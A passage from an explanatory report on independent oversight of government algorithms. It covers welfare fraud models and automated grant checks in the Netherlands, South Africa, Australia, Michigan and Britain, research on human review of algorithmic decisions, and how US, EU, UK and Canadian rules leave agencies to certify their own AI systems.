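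From June to August 2023 the model screened every new application, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22 per cent more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem hardly changed.

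At least one cause was simple. The developers had trained the model on past investigations, and more than half of those cases had needed investigating. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people on benefits. Because problems were far more common in the training data than in the pilot, the model's threshold for flagging an application was too low, and raising it could easily have fixed this.

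The reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction had worked on one set of applications, but that did not guarantee it would work on applications made a year or more later. The city also admitted that investigators had used their own judgement in labelling past cases, so the model may have learned their inconsistencies. Careful preparation could not rule out either problem, and the city found the bias only because it compared the pilot's mistakes across groups.

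The project history on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither account is fully reliable on this point. The model completely replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city had no comparison from the same months. Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city calculated for it under privacy law, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have given a much clearer answer.

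In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences who had followed the project at the city's request, advised ending it. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. Later that month the responsible alderman, Groot Wassink, stopped the project because he could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024, about two years after the Participation Council had advised ending the project.

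Unlike the Participation Council and De Zwart, the alderman could force the city to stop. He also had the results of a trial that the system could fail, which the managers of Robodebt and MiDAS did not have.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020 during the pandemic, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults with almost no income. *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a Wits University article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that new regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases officials treated the result as final.

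The bank check could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. According to Gaffley, the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government put the target group at about 18.3 million. The online-only rule also kept people out, so the checks can't account for the whole fall.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria declared several SRD grant regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, raise the grant progressively, and increase the income limit in line with the cost of living.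 He found that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people, according to Roberts's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026).

The regulations were public, and anyone who read the definition of income could see that it would exclude people who had merely borrowed money, so the case did not depend on access to the software's code. In the Robodebt litigation, too, the fault lay in a rule that the software applied correctly.

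The government appealed. In its papers, the Treasury argued that the judge had wrongly treated a relief grant as a general programme against poverty, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government's lawyers defended the checks as a normal precaution against fraud. They said the system had about 15 million people on it, and that handling their cases manually would lead to "administrative paralysis". They conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal.

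The appeal process was also online-only, according to Gaffley, so people without a phone or internet access would have struggled to use it. The applicants' lawyer disputed the warning about paralysis, arguing that the High Court's order would let new applicants apply in person if they could not apply online, while everyone else could keep using the existing system.

The judges asked why people too poor to own a phone had to apply online, but they reserved their decision. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported on 25 November that the court had still not ruled. The checks continue more than three years after the case began.

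### What outside review cost

Losing the SyRI case did little harm to the Dutch state. The court ordered it to pay €3,250.51 of the claimants' legal costs. That sum was based partly on a fixed scale of lawyers' fees, so the coalition probably spent much more. The government also lost a tool that, as far as outsiders know, had found no new fraud.

Rotterdam gave up a modest benefit when it stopped using the model. If the city ran 1,000 investigations a year, the model's 32 per cent success rate would yield about 320 cases, compared with 210 from random checks. Replacing the model with random checks would therefore mean missing about 110 cases a year. In return, single mothers and people with poor Dutch would be no more likely than anyone else to be investigated. The journalists' review came too late to add to the missed cases, but it led the city to disclose personal records by accident.

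Of the systems that were stopped, Amsterdam's seems the most likely to have become useful. With a new threshold and a longer trial, it might have done better than caseworkers, but the city abandoned it after years of work. The caseworkers were also biased, since they had wrongly investigated women more often than men. The alderman wanted certainty that the model would not discriminate, a standard the caseworkers could not have met either. But the city had no good evidence that the model was better, and applicants would have borne the risk of further experiments.

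South Africa's Treasury estimates that the changes the applicants want could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. That range depends on how far the government raises the grant and the income limit, so it is not the price of fixing the automated checks. Paying the current grant to another million people whom the checks wrongly refused would cost about R4.4 billion a year.

The case has also delayed a permanent policy on income support. Damons reports that the social development department has finished its work on the policy, but the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment. The Treasury also doubts that the country can afford the policy, so it might have stalled anyway. Meanwhile, an applicant whom the checks had wrongly refused every month since the High Court's decision would have missed about R8,100 by November 2026.

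## Which forms of independence were missing

Outside bodies had legal authority over all five agencies that vouched for their own systems, yet four of the systems harmed people for years. The fifth, Australia's aged care tool, belongs with them because its department claimed more than its tests had shown, although nobody yet knows how much harm it has done. The warning dates in the table come from documents that later became public, so there may have been earlier warnings.

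| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Horizon | Aged care tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Department of Human Services | Tax authority | Michigan's unemployment agency | Post Office | Department of Health, Disability and Ageing |
| What it vouched for | Averaging was lawful and long-standing | The law required full repayment | Automatic fraud findings were lawful | Software was reliable; no remote changes | Data and trials supported the results |
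| First documented internal warning | Late 2014, in-house lawyers | August 2013, Social Affairs official | By 2014, doubts about the forms | By 2010, notes on a bug in about 60 branches | After the 2023 trial, hired consultancy |
| Outside bodies with authority | Ombudsman, tribunal, courts | Courts, Ombudsman, data protection authority, parliament | Auditor General, US Labor Department, courts | Courts, parliament | Ombudsman, tribunal, audit office, Senate |
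| What stopped them acting | Misleading answers; rulings covered one person | Court deferred; Ombudsman could only recommend | Reviews came after launch; people missed appeal deadlines | Defendants lacked error records | Rules bind the tribunal; Ombudsman can only recommend |
| Who ended or changed it | Government, facing a court case, November 2019 | Council of State, October 2019 | Agency's director, August 2015 | High Court, December 2019 | Nobody yet |
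| Time elapsed | 5 years from warning | 6 years from warning | 22 months from launch | 9 years from warning | 13 months from launch, unresolved |

In the four older cases, an insider knew of a serious problem before any outside body acted on it, but the knowledge did not reach anyone who was both able and willing to use it.

### The five points in turn

Lack of separation from the agencies mainly affected the people who saw the problems first. Government lawyers in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan objected, but their superiors decided what to do with the advice. Hired reviewers had little more independence. Human Services never took delivery of PwC's report, and the Post Office ended Second Sight's contract. Ombudsmen, public auditors and judges did not answer to the agencies, so their failures need another explanation. But even their separation could be incomplete. According to Mulgan,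 Human Services officials helped the Ombudsman's staff draft the 2017 report on Robodebt and suggested numerous changes in the department's favour.

Access to records was worst in the Horizon cases, where defendants needed error records that Fujitsu held. Dutch judges and members of parliament worked from incomplete files. In Australia, the Ombudsman asked how many Robodebt debts rested on averaging. Mulgan reports that staff drafted an answer of about 75 per cent, but the department replied that the information was not available. From late 2016, the tax office, whose data the scheme used, sought assurances about data matching and got evasive answers. A legal power to demand documents is of little use if officials avoid creating them. One deputy secretary reportedly screamed at a colleague not to put the scheme's possible risks in writing.

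Competence includes being able to analyse a system without relying on the agency's account of it. Juries in the Horizon trials could not analyse the accounting software this way. The Australian Ombudsman had two contradictory legal opinions on averaging but did not obtain one of his own.

The Dutch Council of State's failure is the hardest to blame on missing independence. Its judges had nearly every formal kind of independence. They were separate from the tax authority, knew the law and could bind the agency, yet they deferred to the agency's reading of the law for eight years.

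Where an ombudsman was the main check, that check lacked power. Australia's tribunal could give binding orders, but only about one person's debt at a time. The secretary of Social Services had a legal duty to take note of tribunal decisions, but Mulgan found no evidence that anyone had told the secretary about the Robodebt rulings. The two departments also had no procedure for responding to repeated, similar defeats. In Michigan, the Auditor General's job was to examine systems after the event.

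Publication was missing in all five cases, at least for the most critical documents. The Australian legal opinions, Palmen's memo, Geskey's objections in Michigan and Clarke's advice to the Post Office all stayed internal for years. The consultancy's caution about the aged care algorithm came out through a freedom of information request. Publication was probably the easiest condition to meet, and it could have made up for the absence of some of the others. For example, an ombudsman who cannot stop a scheme can still publish a legal opinion for a claimant's lawyer to use in court.

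### The single change that would have helped most

The best candidate for the missing safeguard in Robodebt is the rule the Royal Commission later proposed, that legal advice on whether a plan needs legislation must go to Cabinet with the plan. Ministers who had read the 2014 legal opinion would almost certainly not have approved the scheme in its unlawful form. Recipients might still have been harmed, because the government might have persuaded parliament to legalise averaging. They would then have faced the same false debts and could not have used the legal argument that eventually defeated the debts.

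The Dutch court changed its reading of the law in 2019 without a new statute, so it could have ruled the same way in 2011. An earlier ruling would very probably have spared many parents from repaying a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall, but it would not have prevented the group investigations or the risk model's use of citizenship.

Michigan could have been required to get the US Labor Department's approval before launch. The department objected to automated fraud findings in 2015 and would probably have done the same in 2013. Its objection would then have stopped some 40,000 fully automated findings, including about 34,000 that the agency later reversed. But staff would have handled those cases instead, and if they had been wrong as often as they were in the cases they did handle, they would have made nearly 18,000 false findings. This estimate is rough because the two groups of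 cases may have differed.

For Horizon, the change would have been to give Seema Misra's lawyers the bug report before her trial in October 2010. This might have halted the prosecutions, as one Post Office manager feared, and prevented several more years of convictions. But a jury could still have believed the Post Office's experts, and the disclosure would have come too late for people convicted in the previous decade. Handing the cases to public prosecutors would not have been enough, since they also won wrongful convictions with Horizon data.

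Australia's health department could have left the override in place. This would surely have helped some people, but nobody can say how many, because the department has not published a comparison of the algorithm's results with clinicians' judgements.

Each of these changes concerns what an existing decision-maker was told, was allowed to do, or was willing to do. None needs a new institution, although the Labor Department would have needed a new power.

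### Other explanations for the failures

A simpler explanation is political pressure. Ministers wanted savings from Robodebt, Michigan collected large penalties, and Dutch politics had turned hard against fraud. Mulgan describes officials who were surprised that Robodebt was going into that year's budget, complained that they had no time to work out the details, and felt "a lot of pressure to get it through". On this view, another reviewer would have changed little, because a determined government will pick a weak one or ignore a strong one. Mulgan thinks the values of public servants matter more than institutional structure.

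Pressure explains why agencies avoided looking for faults, but not when the harm stopped. The government was still counting on savings from Robodebt when it gave up averaging in 2019. The new factor was a court case that the department could not quietly settle. Pressure is therefore both an alternative explanation for the failures and a reason to want independent review. It also limits what such review can achieve, because a government with enough votes can change the law, and a statute already backs the aged care algorithm.

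Another objection is that the software was incidental. Clerks could have averaged incomes or demanded back a full year's childcare benefit by hand, and Dutch officials did apply the all-or-nothing rule themselves. Staff also make many mistakes without software. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that American officials handled nearly half of all food assistance denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. It argues that agencies should measure whether people or machines are more likely to wrongly deprive someone of a benefit.

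Much of this objection is right, since an unlawful rule needs independent legal review whoever applies it. But it does not fit Horizon, where the program itself created false shortfalls, and it does not account for scale. Human Services planned nearly forty times as many Robodebt reviews as its staff had done by hand. Software also applies a wrong rule the same way every time, while clerks' mistakes tend to vary from case to case.

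Weak appeal rights could also be to blame. Cheap, quick appeals might expose errors even if no one certified the system first, but they protect people who don't appeal only if the agency must apply an adverse ruling to similar cases. Dutch parents, subpostmasters and the people MiDAS accused all struggled to contest what the agency said they owed, and better appeals would have helped them. Robodebt recipients did appeal and win, yet the department kept averaging other people's income for more than two years after the first known ruling against it.

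The choice of cases is a harder problem, because these five are notorious and agencies probably certify most government software without disaster. If agencies certified 90 per cent of all systems themselves and this had no effect on the risk of failure, five failures picked at random would still all be self-certified about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). The number of self-certified failures is therefore almost no evidence that self-certification causes harm.

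Better evidence comes from each case's own documents, which show who knew what and who prevented others from finding out. Hindsight can also distort how we read these records, because a warning that proved right stands out among others that officials had good reason to dismiss. But in the case of Robodebt, at least, people recognised the problem at the time. Mulgan notes that during the summer break of 2016–17, the acting secretary, acting deputy secretary and acting chief counsel all recommended independent legal advice on the scheme. They had less of their own reputation at stake than the officials they were replacing.

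### Whether a human reviewer would have caught the errors

Governments often respond to failures like these by requiring a person to review the computer's results. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents that call for such review, including 23 laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

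Green argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click a button. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning can make people trust it more when it is wrong.

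The requirement can also do harm by making a faulty system seem safe to adopt and by shifting blame to junior staff. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigators.

Experiments suggest that reviewers catch some kinds of error much better than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures on companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures from tables, but the researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82 per cent of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules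 for what counted. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference.

Robodebt's averaging and MiDAS's treatment of silence as fraud were errors in the rules, the kind of error these workers missed most often. Beck and colleagues also found that workers rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct one. Michigan's consultants wanted examiners to get extra approval when they disagreed with the computer, which would have discouraged disagreement in a similar way. Requiring aged care assessors to give written reasons for each override would carry some of the same risk.

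Online workers have little at stake, so officials might do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output, and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9 per cent of trials, and West Point military cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. Participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, a design Green considers promising, so the rates of switching may be lower than in ordinary use.

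Welfare caseworkers made both kinds of mistake. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit groups in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food assistance. The 31 who worked alone got 49 per cent right. The others saw suggestions that looked like a chatbot's, and the researchers had set the accuracy of these in advance. Suggestions that were at least 96 per cent accurate raised the caseworkers' score by 27 percentage points. But on easy questions, which caseworkers mostly got right without help, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 22 per cent unaided. These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and officials who specialise in one programme might be better at resisting bad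 advice.

Telling reviewers about a bias may not be enough either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. Some received recommendations from an AI that used gender and nationality, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were as likely to follow it as others were to follow an AI that ignored both characteristics. Professionals without any AI favoured women, but those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

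An agency can also overestimate how much a tool helps its staff. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that drafted follow-up questions for unemployment claims in Colorado. The state's adjudicators rated the tool highly, and results with it were much better than in the agency's past cases. But adjudicators who worked without the tool in the same trial did just as well. An agency that had compared the tool only with its own records would have reported a success and believed it.

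The best evidence for human review comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases in one American county, where teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult an algorithm that scored each child's risk of being removed from home on a scale of 1 to 20. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children in those families than in the control group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

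The workers did not always follow the scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better with the tool than the algorithm would have done alone, though the trial had no algorithm-only group. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff elsewhere who screened calls about child neglect and abuse were less likely to follow a risk tool when a technical fault had produced the wrong score.

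The social workers in the trial had information that the algorithm lacked, were fully free to disagree with it, and could discuss each case with colleagues. By contrast, reviewers in the older benefits cases had to apply the software's own rules or, in the Netherlands, saw a score without the reasons for it. Dutch officials also saw only the applications that the model had selected. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on AI assurance in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

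Human review is more promising in aged care. An assessor usually meets the older person and may notice needs that the questionnaire misses. Restoring the override would make assessors' working conditions much closer to those in the child protection trial. It is still uncertain whether assessors would use the override well, given how inconsistent they were under the old system.

Green wants agencies to stop assuming that human review works. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a report explaining why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human review improves the results. The public would have to review and approve the report before the agency could start. This is a better safeguard than a reviewer at the end of the process, but the agency would still write the report. *Beyond accuracy* warns that one public body may both justify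 an assessment and scrutinise it. Elected ministers approved Robodebt before it began, but they relied on a misleading proposal.

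## Who certifies government AI under current rules

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch risk model all went into use before their governments had general rules on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada now have such rules, and the European Union has passed a law whose main duties for public bodies begin in December 2027. Australia has not yet legislated its own framework. Under the US, UK, Canadian and EU rules, the agency or whoever builds its system still does most of the checking.

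| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how risky a system is | The agency, starting from a list | The law's list, but the builder can claim an exemption | The department decides whether to publish a record | The department, by scoring a questionnaire |
| Who tests it | The agency | The builder, with an outside body for some biometric systems | The department | The department, with a peer reviewer above the lowest level |
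| Who can waive the rules | The agency's chief AI officer | A national regulator | The department can claim an exemption from publishing | No waiver by departments |
| Who outside can inspect or stop it | Auditors can inspect; courts can stop it | Regulators can do both | Auditors can inspect; courts and the privacy regulator can stop it | Auditors can inspect; ministers must approve the riskiest systems |
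| What the public sees | Yearly inventory, summaries of exemptions and waivers | Database entry, hidden for policing and migration | Transparency record | Questionnaire results, summary of the peer review |

### The American rules

The White House's Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, set the current rules for federal agencies in an April 2025 memo, M-25-21. It replaced a Biden-era memo with what FAS, a science policy group, calls a "more flexible, agency-driven model". The memo doesn't cover state agencies such as Michigan's.

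The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision. Under the memo, certain uses are presumed to be high-impact, including deciding claims for benefits, detecting fraud against government services and identifying criminal suspects. But an official can decide that a system with one of these uses does not meet the definition, and need only notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency must publish a summary of the reasons and give OMB the full reasons if it asks for them.

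Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on civil rights. If the vendor will not share the model, the agency can send the vendor test data and collect the results. The agency must also train staff, monitor the system and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal.

The memo requires an independent review of the impact assessment, but the reviewer can be anyone "within the agency" who did not help develop the system. This resembles the internal form of review in the IEEE standard. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, and that official can go ahead despite them, much as Sandra Palmen's managers did after her memo.

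The chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements, including the review, if meeting it would increase risks overall or be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The officer can also exempt pilots of limited scale and duration from the requirements. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

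Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the systems concerned. The memo does not assign any outside body to confirm that they did. OMB can ask for reports, and GAO and the inspectors general can audit agencies, but they cannot order an agency to switch a system off. Intelligence agencies are exempt from these requirements.

### Compliance after the April 2026 deadline

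FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the progress 28 agencies had made shortly after the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to report, filled in every compliance field for 90 high-impact systems in use and withdrew four others. Some of the 90 help doctors read breast exams and colonoscopies. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not published updates.

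Some agencies' assurances did not match their own records. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Energy waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, although the tool needed no waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

Other agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory were no longer high-impact. That may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the inventories seldom include enough information for an outsider to tell a sensible correction from an attempt to avoid the rules.

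Auditors have also found that the inventories leave systems out, so outside reviewers who rely on these lists can't examine those systems. According to GAO, the tax agency's inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said they had contracted to help build criminal cases, and more than a quarter of its entries did not explain how the tool would benefit the agency. The Small Business Administration published no inventories for 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026).

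OMB's guidance does not help auditors much either. A GAO panel of experts identified ten privacy challenges in using AI, and the guidance fully addressed only two, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (2026). One gap was how agencies should evaluate and audit AI that handles sensitive information.

GAO is not guaranteed access to agency records. In 2026 it tried to check whether six agencies had protected their data from misuse by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group with wide access to federal systems. The agencies withheld records that GAO needed, and two disputed its authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). That audit concerned data security, but agencies could resist an audit of their AI in the same way.

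### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use to identify people they stop. It can photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose software compares them with government records and returns possible matches. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

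ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025. In January 2026 DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* listed it as high-impact and already deployed, but marked the testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeal process as "in progress". ICE had been using the app for about eight months without completing the tests that the memo requires before deployment. It had not breached the memo's deadline, which was still three months away, but people stopped during those eight months lacked the protection that testing was meant to provide.

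ICE also states in its entry that it did not train, test or evaluate the AI models behind the app, and refers readers to CBP's entry. It is reasonable for CBP, as the models' owner, to test them, but its results from, say, airports may not apply to photographs that officers take in the street. ICE therefore also needs to test the app in the conditions where its officers use it.

Privacy law provided another check. DHS uses a short form called a privacy threshold analysis to decide whether a new system needs a full privacy impact assessment (Biometric Update, *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*). According to its form, Mobile Fortify needed a full assessment. In a joint letter, the privacy organisation EPIC and other campaign groups complained that ICE had not carried out one specifically for the app (EPIC, 2025).

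DHS missed the April deadline and posted its updated inventory in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). In its entry, ICE now reported having "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gave no results from them and no error rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

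The error rate matters in this kind of search because even a very low rate can produce many false matches. The news site 404 Media, which EPIC cites, reported that the app drew on 200 million images. Suppose the software wrongly matched two different faces only once in a billion comparisons, a hypothetical and extremely low rate. If each comparison were independent, nearly one in five people who were not in the database would match someone who was. A reader of the inventory cannot tell whether the real rate is higher or lower.

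The rest of DHS's update shows how much depends on how a system is classified. CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers from high-impact without explanation and deleted its earlier description of safeguards. ICE relabelled its licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025, and pilots can be exempt from the requirements. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that when DHS lowers a system's risk rating, "the file gets thinner". DHS made one change in the other direction, upgrading an airport screening tool to high-impact and describing its safeguards.

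DHS had classed 55 of its 238 AI uses as high-impact, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. It had decided that another 49 were not, although they were on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. DHS had therefore exempted nearly half of these 104 uses. One of the 49 is ELITE, which extracts addresses from records to give ICE officers leads. DHS argues that ELITE's output isn't a principal basis for officers' actions because they check the leads before they act. That depends on how often officers reject a lead, and the inventory doesn't include that figure.

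GAO reviewed the January inventory and found that it contained the required information, but did not check whether the systems worked. In an earlier audit, the DHS inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had left out of its public reporting without a formal justification.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act itself lists high-risk uses. These include public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential benefits and whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, as well as many uses in policing, migration and the courts. A system's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The provider can still conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, but must record its reasons and show them to a regulator on request. This exemption never covers systems that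 profile people, so the Dutch benefits model, which scored individual applicants, would probably have counted as high-risk.

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before anyone uses it, to check that it meets the act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most public-sector uses, the provider does the assessment by "internal control", without an outside body. The provider examines its own documents and procedures, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. A tax authority that builds its own risk model is both the provider and the deploying agency, so it would be vouching for its own system, and citizens could easily mistake the CE mark for outside approval.

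The main exception covers biometric systems that identify people remotely, infer their emotions or sort them by sensitive traits. Their providers can rely on internal control only if they fully follow technical standards that the EU has recognised. If they do not, or if no such standards exist, an outside assessor must examine the system. The national regulator is the assessor for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. A European version of Mobile Fortify might face an outside check before launch if a photograph taken at close range counts as "remote" identification.

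Public bodies must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it may affect, the specific risks of harm, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The agency then notifies the regulator of the results but does not need its approval. As with the American impact assessment, the agency therefore judges its own plans.

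Outside bodies have more power under this act than under the American memo. Regulators can demand documents, obtain source code in some circumstances and order a provider to withdraw a system. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documents, and can ask the regulator to organise a test if the documents aren't enough to tell whether a system has broken the law. Only a regulator can allow a system to be used before its conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases the police can start using a system before requesting permission, but they must stop and discard the results if the regulator refuses.

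The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A system that police also use against ordinary crime still has to comply. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists, including benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. A benefits agency that launches a risk model in 2026 can therefore use it for years before these provisions require it to show a regulator anything.

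### Britain's transparency records and welfare models

The United Kingdom has no equivalent law on government AI. Its main general rule is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government made mandatory for central departments in 2024. A department must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record describes what the tool does, the data it uses, how staff use its output and what risks the department has found.

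The standard only requires disclosure. It does not require anyone outside the department to check that a record is true, and a department can launch a tool even if its record describes serious risks. Departments can also withhold information, for instance to protect national security or to stop people from gaming a fraud-detection model. Departments were slow to comply at first. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records existed in January.

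Fraud models show the limits of this approach. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, has used machine learning to flag suspicious claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that the department's own fairness analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not analysed race, sex or religion. It said there was no immediate concern about discrimination because staff made the final decision.

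The analysis became public through a freedom of information request. Its findings deserve more weight than a favourable result would have, because the department was reporting a problem with its own model. But they don't show how many people the model wrongly flagged. To work that out, outsiders would need to know how often the department found a real problem in the flagged claims from each group. For example, if the model flagged 1,000 disabled and 1,000 non-disabled claimants, and the department found errors in 200 of the disabled claimants' claims and 400 of the others', the model would have wrongly flagged 800 disabled people and 600 non-disabled people.

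In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of these referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The reply, reproduced in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It listed measures against fraud and error, which the department expects to save £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31, but gave no outcomes for any group.

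The word "directly" mattered, because in November MPs learned that the department was testing a model on live claims. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the model helps select Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. A review is not a fraud investigation, so the October answer may have been accurate. But it did not tell MPs whether AI affects who has to prove that their claim is correct, which was the point of the question.

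The department says staff will make all the decisions. It defended the earlier model the same way, but this does not address who gets selected. Like the Dutch officials, staff cannot judge a model's choices if they see only the claims it has picked. The department could also send them a random sample of claims, without telling them which ones the model had chosen, and publish the results for each group.

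Outside bodies can examine these models. The Information Commissioner can order the department to stop using personal data unlawfully, and claimants can go to court. The National Audit Office (NAO) can inspect the department's records but cannot halt a model. The NAO's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026), published in October, found that the department was experimenting in valuable ways and had a sensible approach to testing ideas before expanding them. It examined how the department innovates, based on six examples, so ministers should not cite it as evidence that the department's fraud models are fair.

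### Canada's questionnaire and peer review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers most federal departments but not national security systems. Before launching a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire about the system and the decisions it will affect. The resulting score places the system in one of four levels, ranging from Level I for decisions with little or brief effect on people to Level IV for those with very serious and irreversible effects.

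The department answers the questionnaire itself. If its answers earn at least 80 per cent of the available points for reducing risk, the system's risk score is cut by 15 per cent. A system that scores 55 per cent would be in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The reduction would bring it below 50 per cent and into Level II, where the software can decide alone. A few generous answers about consultation or data quality could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision-maker.

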